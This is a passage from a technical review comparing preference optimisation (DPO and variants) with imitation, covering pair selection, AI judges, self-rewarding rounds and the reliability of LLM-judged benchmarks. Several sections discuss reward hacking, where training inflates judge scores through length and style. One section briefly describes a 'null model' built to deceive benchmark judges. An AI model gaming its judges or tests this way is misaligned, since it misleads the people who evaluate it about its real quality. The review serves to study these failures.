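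Narrow-gap pairs are commonly discarded, but the paper's method, MixDPO, uses them for imitation. It first trains with DPO on the wide-gap pairs, starting with the widest, then switches to SFT on the chosen answers from the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps. If two answers are about equally good, their ranking may be little better than a guess, but both may still be worth copying.

MixDPO raised Llama's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO and 3.7% for the starting model. It also scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench (6.17 versus 5.94), but lower on Arena-Hard (16.6% versus 20.4%). The results were very sensitive to the gap below which MixDPO used SFT. A threshold of 1 gave 6.5% on AlpacaEval, and raising it to 1.5 gave 3.8%, almost no better than the starting model.

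These results are stronger evidence for using a little imitation after DPO than for any special value in narrow-gap pairs. The main ablation compares SFT on those pairs with continuing DPO on them or dropping them. It doesn't include SFT on the same number of chosen answers from wide-gap pairs, which might have worked just as well.

The approach also helped on data from the SimPO project, which pairs Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own answers. DPO scored 19.5% with this data and MixDPO scored 29.5%. These scores can depend heavily on the judge. Pang, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and their DPO score is far below the 48.2% that Xiao and colleagues quote for a DPO model from the same project. The ten-point gain therefore can't be compared directly with the four points that Xiao and colleagues gained by choosing from more samples.

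### Choosing pairs before anyone has judged them

The recipes so far score every answer before picking a pair, which may cost too much if people do the scoring. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, consider a developer who can generate many answers cheaply but can afford to have only a few pairs labelled. The developer can't choose the best and worst answers because nobody yet knows which they are.

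They measure the value of a set of comparisons with two matrices. One, I, describes how strongly each possible change to the model's parameters would affect its answers. The other, Σ, describes how much the chosen comparisons reveal about each of those changes. They prove that after n comparisons, the trained model's shortfall from the best achievable one is at most a constant times

trace(I × Σ⁻¹) ÷ n

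They also prove that no method can do better on average than a smaller constant times the same quantity. The proofs assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the model being trained can represent the best solution, which may be only roughly true of a large network.

Suppose a model can improve in two independent ways, by being clearer (importance 4) and by avoiding dangerous advice (importance 1), and each comparison tests only one of them. If a share p of the comparisons tests clarity, the trace is 4/p + 1/(1 − p). An even split gives 10, and the best split, with two thirds of the comparisons on clarity, gives 9. If 95% of the comparisons test dangerous advice, the trace is 81, so the developer would need about nine times as many labels as with the best split to get the same guarantee. Pairs with the widest gaps could have this problem if most of them differ in the same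 obvious way.

In one language-model test, Han and colleagues had GPT-2-large write eight continuations for each of 175 film-review prompts and labelled one pair per prompt. The reward was positive sentiment. Pairs chosen with their criterion gave a better trade-off between reward and distance from the frozen copy than arbitrary pairs did. In another test, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on 50% or 60% of the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF, and GPT-4.1 judged the model trained on their selection better. Neither test included best-worst pairs.

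*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a different selection rule, with less success. The method repeatedly sampled answers from the current model and chose the prompts on which they varied most. From those prompts it took the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, the quantity β log(π / π₀) that DPO compares. A judge labelled the pairs only after they were selected. Across four models with up to 7 billion parameters, this did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

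The rule did sometimes prevent a collapse in general accuracy. When Gemma-2B trained on random pairs for harmlessness, its average accuracy on general tests fell by 9.6 points with one reward model scoring the answers and by 12.4 with another. With selected pairs, it barely changed. The average losses came from sharp drops in a few runs, and the differences between random and selected pairs were much smaller for the stronger models.

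The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because the papers selected pairs under different conditions. Han and colleagues selected once from a fixed pool, using a criterion applied to all the comparisons together. Oh and colleagues drew fresh answers throughout training, so even random pairs reflected the model's current behaviour, and they chose each pair separately using the model's implicit reward.

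*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) presents GAP-DPO, which uses a judge to score all the sampled answers. For each pair, it multiplies the gap between the two scores by the weight DPO will give the pair, then picks the pair with the largest product. A pair with a gap of 3 and a weight of 0.4 gets 1.2, so it is chosen over a pair with a gap of 7 and a weight of 0.1, which gets 0.7. This is meant to avoid training on contrasts the model has already learned. But DPO starts with a weight of 0.5 for every pair, and with equal weights the pair with the widest gap would always be chosen, so the method has to estimate the weights with a proxy.

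### Selecting across prompts

Filtering pairs by score also changes which prompts remain, and this can matter more than the score gap. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, examined five public preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the reward model's ranking matched the label on only 70–80% of pairs. Some mismatches may be the reward model's mistakes, but others involved nearly identical answers.

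They then built a smaller dataset, UltraMix, from all five. Their first version kept pairs with well-written prompts and chosen answers whose reward-model scores were fairly high and above those of the rejected answers. It had 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. A Llama model trained on it averaged 54.2 on 14 tests, compared with 54.0 for one trained on TuluDPO, but did worse on coding and on following precise instructions.

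The filters had removed too many prompts that asked for information or reasoning. Djuhera and colleagues added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, which raised the average to 55.4, and then 3,000 information and reasoning pairs, which raised it to 56.0. They accepted less well-written prompts for the information and reasoning pairs. Most of the improvement over TuluDPO therefore came from restoring the mixture of tasks, and only a little came from the initial filtering.

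Taking the best and worst answers to every prompt avoids this problem, because each prompt still supplies one pair. Requiring a minimum score gap between the two answers, as RS-DPO does, can bring the problem back, because it removes prompts from the training set when all the model's answers score about the same.

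## How much depends on the judge, and do repeated rounds keep helping?

Every rule for choosing pairs needs a judge to compare the model's samples and rank them, and judges make mistakes.

### What a wrong label costs

If a judge labels a pair the wrong way round, DPO pushes in exactly the opposite direction. A judge that is right with probability p therefore produces an average push of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, times the push from a perfect judge. In the four-answer example, one step on A over D with perfect labels raised the expected reward from 0.40 to 0.58. Less accurate judges achieve less:

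| Judge is right | Average push | Expected reward after one average step | Pairs needed, compared with the 90% judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.49 | 5 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.44 | 43 |

The last column gives the relative number of pairs needed for the right direction to stand out equally clearly from the noise. This number is proportional to p(1 − p) / (2p − 1)², so it grows much faster than the push shrinks.

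Even the 60% judge is useful if there are enough pairs and its mistakes are random. If DPO with β = 0.1 trains the model until it reproduces that judge's 60:40 split, the odds of A against D rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. But a judge that always favours longer answers repeats the same mistake across the whole dataset, and more pairs only reinforce it.

### Where the ranking comes from

Using a trained reward model as the judge means relying indirectly on the preference labels it learned from. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, used PairRM, a judge with only 0.4 billion parameters, to pick the best and worst of five answers. After three rounds with their own variant of preference optimisation, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 38.8% on AlpacaEval 2. They emphasise that they used no answers or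 preferences from GPT-4 or another stronger language model. But the method still relied on human supervision, because PairRM was trained on human preference data.

A model can also judge its own answers with a suitable prompt. The outside knowledge then comes from its earlier training as an assistant, often with some extra examples of how to grade. Accuracy depends heavily on how the model is asked. In *IPO*, a method unrelated to the IPO loss mentioned earlier, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked models whether an answer was acceptable and used the probability of "Yes" as the answer's score. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known labels, Llama-3-8B-Instruct ranked 69.1% of pairs correctly this way, but only 31.9% when it graded each answer out of 5. The second figure is below chance because the model often gave both answers the same grade, and ties counted as failures.

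Garg and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with one round of DPO on the best and worst of four answers. Its average on five tests was 54.4 with the "Yes" scores, 53.1 with a Skywork reward model as the judge, and 48.0 with coarse grades out of 5. The last is below the average before training, which the paper gives as 53.5, although the five scores it lists average 50.8. The researchers ran each version once, on 500 questions per test, so the small gap between the first two is weak evidence that either judge is better.

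DPO training also produces a judge as a by-product. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this judge in a method called DICE. It scores an answer by its implicit reward, β log(π / π₀), which rises as DPO makes the answer more likely. Suppose DPO has raised one answer's log-probability from −130 to −120 and another's from −104 to −100. If β is 0.1, their scores are 1.0 and 0.4. The first answer ranks higher even though the model is far less likely to write it. The score extends the preferences learned in the first round of DPO to new answers, so its outside knowledge comes from the preference labels used in that round. For DICE, those labels came from UltraFeedback, which used GPT-4 to produce them.

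On 500 pairs of answers from Zephyr, a Mistral model already trained with DPO, the implied score agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time. An ordinary reward model trained from the same starting point on the same preferences agreed 62.4% of the time, and another trained on 555,000 pairs agreed 65.6% of the time. If GPT-4o's labels are correct, the implied score gives an average push toward the better answer about 1.6 times as large as the first reward model's. Chen, Liu and colleagues don't expect this advantage to hold generally, since reward models with enough data do better across a wider range of tasks.

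### Changing the judge and changing the writer

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) used almost no outside material in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*. In their method, SAO, a model invents prompts that personas from a public collection might write, produces two answers to each prompt, and picks the better one. It then trains on the pairs with SimPO.

With 60,000 prompts, Gemma-2-9B-it's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose 18.1 points, from 51.1% to 69.2%. Its MT-Bench score rose from 8.41 to 8.66 and its Arena-Hard score from 40.8% to 54.3%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 10.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, but nothing on MT-Bench.

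Both models were already capable assistants, and their ability to judge came mainly from their earlier training. Among weaker models, Gemma-2-2B-it gained 8.1 points on AlpacaEval, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost 1.8. Yin and colleagues suspect that some small models can't judge well enough to teach themselves.

They also trained Gemma-2-9B-it on 10,000 prompts while varying which model wrote the answers and which one ranked them. Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged the AlpacaEval results.

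| Writer | Judge | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | n/a | 56.5% | 39.3% |
| Gemma | Gemma | 70.3% | 74.1% |
| Llama | Gemma | 67.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemma | Llama | 58.4% | 34.4% |
| Llama | Llama | 59.3% | 34.4% |

Replacing Gemma with Llama as the judge lowered the score by 8 to 12 points after adjusting for length. Using Llama instead of Gemma to write the answers lowered the score by 3 points when Gemma was the judge and raised it slightly when Llama was. In this experiment, the choice of judge mattered much more than whether the model had written the answers itself.

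It is less clear that Gemma's rankings were generally better. GPT-4o's rankings led to a win rate of 63.4%, while GPT-4o-mini's led to 71.5%. GPT-4o is unlikely to be the poorer judge, so the rankings that raise AlpacaEval scores most may not be the most accurate. The benefit of Gemma's rankings also varied with the test's judge. The length-controlled gain was 13.8 points with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge, but between 4.1 and 10.6 points with three other large models.

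Random labels reduced the raw win rate to 8.8%. Under DPO, random labels have no effect on average at the start of training, because the updates cancel out. SimPO has no frozen copy of the model and compares the average log-probability per token in each answer. With random labels, it therefore tends to lower the probability of whichever answer has the higher average, which may explain the drop in win rate.

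### Training the judge as well

If a fixed judge limits progress, improving the judge during training might help. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tests this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, building on the self-rewarding method of Yuan and colleagues. The model first learns to grade from human rankings in Open Assistant. In each of four rounds, it writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and grades every answer eleven times. The answers' average grades determine which pairs are used to train the model to answer.

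For each prompt, the method trains the judge using the answer whose grades varied most. The same model compares its own written judgments of that answer, and the best and worst become another preference pair. The method trains the judge only in the first two rounds.

Meta-Rewarding reached a length-controlled win rate of 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2, versus 35.5% for the same procedure without judge training. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 29.1% with judge training and 27.3% without it, each with a margin of error of about two points.

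The final judges were almost equally good. GPT-4 agreed with the trained judge's choice of best and worst answers 64.5% of the time, and with the other run's judge 64.4% of the time. After the first round, though, the figures were 60.1% and 55.2%, which would give the trained judge about twice the average push of the other. Better labels early on may explain the higher final score. Even the best of these judges disagreed with GPT-4 about a third of the time, yet both models improved considerably, as the calculation for random mistakes would predict.

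Judge training also introduced biases. When comparing two judgments, the model initially chose the one with the higher grade 63.0% of the time, but this rose to 97.7% after one round of training. The judge became more generous as a result, and its average grade rose from 4.1 out of 5 to more than 4.7, leaving less room to distinguish good answers from excellent ones.

### What happens over several rounds

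Repeated training works much better when each round uses new pairs. In each round of DICE, the current model writes sixteen new answers per prompt, and the previous round's model becomes the frozen copy. Chen, Liu and colleagues also trained Zephyr repeatedly on a fixed set of UltraFeedback pairs. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 12.7% to 13.4% in the first round, then fell to 5.0% in the second. A Llama model did not collapse on fixed pairs, but its win rate reached only 21.0%, compared with 27.6% under DICE.

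In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared several judges over three rounds. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B to follow instructions and grade answers, then used 4,000 prompts per round. The table shows their results and those of the other repeated methods as length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
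|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, self-judging | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta-Rewarding | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Zephyr, DICE | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | n/a | n/a |
| Llama-3-8B after DPO, DICE | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | n/a | n/a |
| Mistral 7B, self-judging | 10.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% | n/a |
| Mistral 7B, implied DPO score | 10.7% | 10.4% | 12.5% | 14.2% | n/a |
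| Mistral 7B, Skywork reward model | 10.2% | 12.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | n/a |
| Mistral 7B, two internal judges that agree | 10.8% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 24.9% | n/a |

Most models kept improving for two or three rounds, but often by less each time. SAO's first round added 13.8 points and its second added 3.9. Chen, Liu and colleagues saw no further improvement after the third round. When Mistral 7B judged itself by grading answers, it lost everything it had gained.

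Zhou and colleagues trace Mistral's problem to unreliable labels. A self-rewarding model contains two judges, since it can grade answers when prompted and also has an implied DPO score. On new pairs, these two judges disagreed about half the time. If they are right with probabilities p and q and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

½ + ½ × (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

This equals one half only if at least one judge is no better than chance. That judge was probably the prompted Mistral judge, which was right on only about half of the RewardBench pairs it could rank.

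The method in the last row trains the two judges to agree and uses a pair for DPO only when they do. If both judges are right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the labels they agree on are right 84% of the time. But two judges inside the same model may share biases, which agreement can't correct. The method also includes several other changes, such as a length penalty and multiple judging prompts. Removing any one part from the third round reduced the final score by no more than 2.5 points.

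### Why the best and worst answers grow alike

As training concentrates probability on the answers a model is already likely to give, its samples become more similar. *AIPO* (2024) reports that the chosen and rejected answers in self-generated pairs are unusually similar, and that the model gives both a high probability. The paper argues that this makes the answers hard for a reward model to rank, and suggests that DPO may then produce longer and less informative answers.

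A judge whose errors are as large as the real differences in quality starts at 75% accuracy on random pairs. If the spread in quality halves while the errors stay the same size, accuracy falls to 65%. If the spread halves again, accuracy falls to 58%, and the average push drops to about a third of its original strength.

Even with perfect labels, the model would learn less from two similar answers, because DPO's push toward the preferred answer and its push away from the rejected one largely cancel. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) bounds the remaining push by the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers, and finds that this distance shrinks over successive rounds. To counter this, the paper takes rejected answers from an earlier version of the model and uses a more advanced version to guide the choice of preferred answers. This restores the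 contrast between the answers, but some of that contrast then comes from the difference between two models, as in the pairs Geng and colleagues built from larger and smaller models.

### A theory of self-rewarding

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated rounds can overcome a poor start. Their theory uses a simpler reward than the experiments do, namely the log-probability that the current model gives to its own answer. No judge reads the answer. In the notation used here, the ideal result of each round is

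πₜ₊₁(y | x) is proportional to πₜ(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

If β is 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. In the four-answer example, B starts as the most likely answer, with probability 0.40. Three rounds raise it to 0.91 and almost eliminate A, the best answer. The expected reward dips at first, then moves towards B's reward of 0.5. If D had started as the most likely answer, the expected reward would have moved towards zero.

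The theorem is about this concentration. It counts a prompt as a failure if the final model gives its own most likely answer a probability of no more than 1 − δ. After T rounds with n samples each, the share of failures is at most, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

[1 / (γδ√n)] × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here κ₀ measures how uncertain the starting model is. It is the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely answer, so it would be 2.5 for the four-answer prompt. The term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially with more rounds, and in that sense the process overcomes a poor start. Fu and colleagues show that with a single round, for some starting models, every method of this kind fails unless n is large compared with κ₀.

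The proof assumes that the model can represent the ideal solution and that β is small, at most around 1/√n. It also assumes that the most likely answer has probability at least some c > 0 for every prompt and round, and that the log-probability gap between the top two answers never falls below γ.

The assumption about c is demanding for long answers. If the most likely answer has 300 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, its total probability is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Ignoring γ, δ and the other constants, the bound is then informative only if each round has more than about 50 trillion samples. Fu and colleagues point out that their theory predicts fast early gains followed by a plateau, as seen in experiments. However, increasingly similar answers and saturated grades would produce the same pattern. The theorem also doesn't imply that people would like the final answers better.

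### When the judge's score and the quality part ways

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the judge's score after real quality has stopped improving or begun to fall. In the rug example, answer A scored 8.5, and answer C, which gave the same advice after three paragraphs about candles, scored 6. If the judge mistakenly added one point for every extra paragraph, C would score 9 and become the chosen answer. The model would then write more answers like C, and in the next round the longest of those would tend to score highest.

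Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds using its grades of its own answers. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, while its average answer grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. The length-controlled win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round, then fell to 24.0% by the third. They did not track the training judge's scores, but the results suggest that after the first round the model was learning mostly to write longer answers.

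Correcting for length can help a great deal. In the first round of DICE on Zephyr, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Training on these pairs alone raised the length-controlled win rate only from 12.7% to 13.3%. Chen, Liu and colleagues then penalized each character, setting the penalty so that chosen and rejected answers had about the same average length, and the win rate reached 18.9%. Doubling the penalty cut the average answer to 876 characters and the win rate to 14.4%.

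Meta-Rewarding instead treats answers with similar grades as equally good, then chooses the shortest from the top group and rejects the longest from the bottom group. Such corrections work only for biases the developer has noticed and can measure. Wu and colleagues report the broader problem that repeated DPO against PairRM's scores tended to worsen results on other benchmarks.

### Does imitation have a comparable failure?

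Imitation has no training judge for the model to exploit, but it can teach an expert's style without the expert's competence. SFT gives every token in a reference response the same weight. Layout, tone and stock phrases recur across thousands of references, while a particular fact, such as that hot water damages wool, may appear in only one. A model can therefore reduce its loss a good deal by learning the style, even if it learns little of the knowledge.

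The evidence here that style is easier to copy than competence is indirect. Shi and colleagues found that imitating DeepSeek-V3 closed much more of the gap to the teacher on AlpacaEval than on Arena-Hard, as one would expect if this were true. Garg and colleagues saw a more basic failure when SFT on a public instruction dataset lowered a 1-billion-parameter Llama's average on five tests from 9.1 to 7.8. They attribute the drop to memorised instructions and repetitive answers.

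Imitating reference answers should be less likely to keep exaggerating a style than training against a biased judge. The SFT loss is lowest when the model matches the references, whereas a judge that favours length may reward every extra paragraph. Imitation can still overshoot, as SFT did in the bold-headings experiment by Geng and colleagues.

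## Do gains on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench show a better assistant?

Most of the chat results come from tests in which a language model judges the answers. If that judge and the one used in training both give higher scores to long answers with many headings, training can raise the test score without making the answers more useful. That would give preference optimisation an unfair advantage over imitating reference answers, which uses no judge in training.

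### From verdicts to a score

AlpacaEval shows the judge the two answers in random order. The win rate is the average probability the judge assigns to the tested model's answer being better, so a narrow preference counts for less than a clear one. If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on three instructions, the win rate is 57%.

GPT-4 grades each MT-Bench reply on its own, without comparing it to a baseline. Zheng and colleagues, who created the test, found that this method produced more ties than comparing answers directly.

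*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes how Arena-Hard compares answers directly. The judge first writes its own answer to the question, then rates the two answers against each other on a five-point scale. It judges each question twice, swapping the order of the answers, because judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers, it reached the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. Arena-Hard then uses a Bradley–Terry model to turn its 1,000 verdicts into a score.

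### Adjusting for length

AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length, partly because people had shown a similar preference for long answers. This became a serious weakness once developers began competing on its leaderboard. Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or as detailed as possible, and compared the results with its normal answers. The concise answers had a raw win rate of 22.9%, and the detailed answers 64.3%.

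Their correction is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict for a tested model m, a baseline b and an instruction x:

P(m wins on x) = σ[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

The first term is the general difference in quality between the two models. In the second, d is the length of m's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge. Because the tanh function flattens out, this term is 0.76 × φ for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and only 0.995 × φ for one three standard deviations longer. In the last term, γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ values let difficulty affect each model differently.

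After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = average of σ[(θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

Suppose two models are equally good, each with a quality term of −0.85, and φ is 0.5. One always writes answers a standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the other a standard deviation shorter. Without the difficulty term, their raw win rates are 38% and 23%, but both have a length-controlled win rate of 30%.

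Something similar happened on the leaderboard in March 2024 with a Mistral model that the company Snorkel had trained with DPO. Snorkel used a reward model to pick the best of sixteen answers to each instruction.

| Model | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Snorkel's Mistral | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
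| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% |

Snorkel's model had more than twice GPT-4's raw win rate, but the adjustment puts them level.

Adjusting for length doesn't remove the whole effect of a wordier style. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a length-controlled win rate of 21.6% when asked to be concise and 33.8% when asked for detail. Some of that difference may reflect better answers, since detail can add useful information. But a one-sentence request changed the score by about 12 points, as much as many of the training methods compared here did.

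The length correction leaves the effects of headings, lists and a confident tone in the quality term, although Dubois and colleagues note that the regression could include such features too. The estimate is least reliable for a model that nearly always writes much more than the baseline, because the regression then has few answers of similar length to learn from. The correction can also be exploited. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the adjusted rate was 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

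### How well the tests agree with people

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the first question of each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time, excluding ties. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

The six models in that study ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, to GPT-4. Agreement was nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs of models but only about 70% for the closest. Two versions of a model that were trained differently are usually close in quality, so the 70% figure is more relevant here.

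The best-known evidence for AlpacaEval is how closely its rankings match those of Chatbot Arena, where the public votes. Dubois and colleagues reported in 2024 that controlling for answer length raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.94 to 0.98. But the 38 models compared differed widely in ability, and a test that ranks them well may still be unable to rank two variants of Llama-3-8B. Agreement on single comparisons is much lower. Zhao and colleagues cite figures from AlpacaEval's developers of 68.5% agreement with people when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge and 67.5% when Llama 3 70B is.

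As in training, a judge's random mistakes average out over hundreds of comparisons, but a consistent preference for one style doesn't.

### How large a difference has to be

If a model wins half of its 805 comparisons and each verdict is a plain win or loss, the standard error of its win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 805), or 1.8 percentage points. Using the judge's probabilities instead lowers this a little. Zhao and colleagues report standard errors of about 1.5 points for raw win rates between 42% and 48%. Their standard errors of about 0.8 points for length-controlled win rates leave out most of the uncertainty from having only 805 instructions, for the reason Tsai and colleagues identified.

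A comparison between two trained models involves two such errors. If each is 1.5 points and they are independent, the gap has to exceed about 4 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. But both models answer the same instructions, so some of the error cancels. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, a gap of about 3 points is enough.

Small differences in win rate can reverse when the judge changes. Zhao and colleagues added six modifications to DPO, one at a time, and had both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B judge the same models. Four of the six lowered the length-controlled win rate under GPT-4 Turbo but raised it under Llama, and none of those four changed it by more than 2.9 points under either judge. Their final method, which combined several modifications, made a larger improvement over DPO under both judges, gaining 9.8 points with GPT-4 Turbo and 6.2 with Llama.

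Standard errors also leave out the effect of trying many settings and reporting the best. If a developer tries ten equally good settings, and each score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Zhao and colleagues tuned several settings on AlpacaEval itself, which is common. A new method often gets more of this tuning than the SFT run it is compared with.

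MT-Bench is much noisier. Suppose its grades have a standard deviation of 2 points. If all 160 grades were independent, the standard error of a model's score would be 2 / √160, or 0.16. But the two replies in a conversation are about the same topic, and their grades tend to be high or low together. If the correlation between those grades is 0.5, the standard error is 0.19.

If two models' results on the same questions have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their scores again has a standard error of 0.19. Two equally good models would differ by at least 0.1 about 60% of the time and by at least 0.2 about 30% of the time. Detecting a true difference of 0.1 would take around 1,200 questions instead of 80. On these assumptions, the rise from 6.78 to 7.25 in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding experiment is probably real, but the 0.09 lead of best-worst DPO over imitation in Khaki and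 colleagues' WebGPT runs is too small to be evidence that best-worst DPO is better.

Li and colleagues, who built Arena-Hard, measured the same problem in 2024 by checking how often two models' 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The intervals were separate for 87.4% of model pairs on Arena-Hard, 83.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and only 22.6% on MT-Bench.

### Do these tests favour preference optimisation?

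The self-rewarding experiment looks like a clear case of the training judge and the test judge both favoring longer answers. Over two rounds of DPO, the average answer length grew from 1,092 to 2,552 (presumably characters), while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 doubled. Yuan and colleagues reported only the raw win rate. They noted that a language model supplied both the training reward and much of the final evaluation, which could hide reward hacking.

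To test whether AI judges favor longer answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each one with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 8.7% of the time. So a model probably can't get a better rating from GPT-4 just by repeating itself, though it may do so by adding unnecessary detail.

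Feuer and colleagues tested how much style affects judges' scores compared with accuracy. They took answers to the Arena-Hard questions from a Llama-3-8B model trained with SFT and DPO, altered them all in the same way, and measured how much of its score the model lost. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

| Change to every answer | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
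| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

It is difficult to defend a test that penalizes brevity so much more than an important factual error in every answer, even though people would dislike sarcasm too and heavy compression can make a good explanation hard to follow. Feuer and colleagues also replaced Arena-Hard's carefully chosen questions with questions from internet forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking of models hardly changed, which suggests that the scores depend only modestly on what the questions are about.

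They also asked judges to rate style, correctness and other qualities separately. Style ratings had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, and correctness ratings had a correlation of 0.88. This is weaker evidence than the results from the altered answers, because the same judge gave all the ratings, and a good overall impression may have raised its rating for style.

Judges can also favour models that learned from the judge or a closely related model, which seems to give imitation an advantage. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Mistral 7B on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each teacher then compared the two students' answers. The bias score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under the two teachers, as a percentage of that average. If each student wins 60% of comparisons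 when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other does, the score is 20%.

After SFT on the teachers' answers, the bias score was 23.6%, averaged over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. If the two students were equally good, each would win about 62% of the time when its own teacher was the judge and 38% when the other teacher was. When the students instead learned first from human-written answers and then trained with DPO on pairs that GPT-4o or Gemini had ranked, the score fell to 5.2%, which corresponds to 53% and 47%. A ranking shows the student only which of two answers the teacher preferred, rather than the full phrasing and layout of the teacher's own answer.

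There was almost no bias when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were the two teachers. The bias was also weaker, at 8.9%, when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the original teachers as judges. That setup is closer to how AlpacaEval 2 would judge a student of GPT-4o. In a later check, rewriting the answers to remove their style or formatting roughly halved the bias between the GPT and Gemini students.

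This kind of favouritism also can't explain why imitating DeepSeek-V3 worked so well for Shi and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini is more closely related to AlpacaEval's judge than DeepSeek-V3 is, yet the model that imitated GPT-4o-mini scored 25 points lower than the one that imitated DeepSeek-V3.

However, *Preference Leakage* measures only disagreement between judges. If GPT-4o and Gemini both overrate long answers with many headings, they will overrate the same model, and the bias score won't reflect it. The low score for DPO therefore eases the worry about favouritism between related models, but not the worry about length and formatting.

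A model can also score well on these benchmarks by deliberately deceiving the judge. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant answer to every prompt, yet reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 9.55 on MT-Bench. They wrote that answer to mislead the judge, which none of the training methods here is designed to do. The result is a good reason to distrust an unexplained leaderboard entry, but it doesn't make ordinary comparisons within a paper worthless.

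### Tests that need no judge

If preference optimisation only taught models to score well with judges, its advantage would disappear on tests with known answers. Feuer and colleagues combined 19 such tests, covering world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They tested Llama-3-8B base models after SFT on one of three datasets, and again after a round of DPO on UltraFeedback.

| Training | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
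|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Tülu's data | 4.3 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 |
| The same, then DPO | 12.4 | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 |
| SFT on Magpie | 18.0 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 |
| The same, then DPO | 40.8 | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 |
| SFT on UltraChat | 9.2 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 |
| The same, then DPO | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 |

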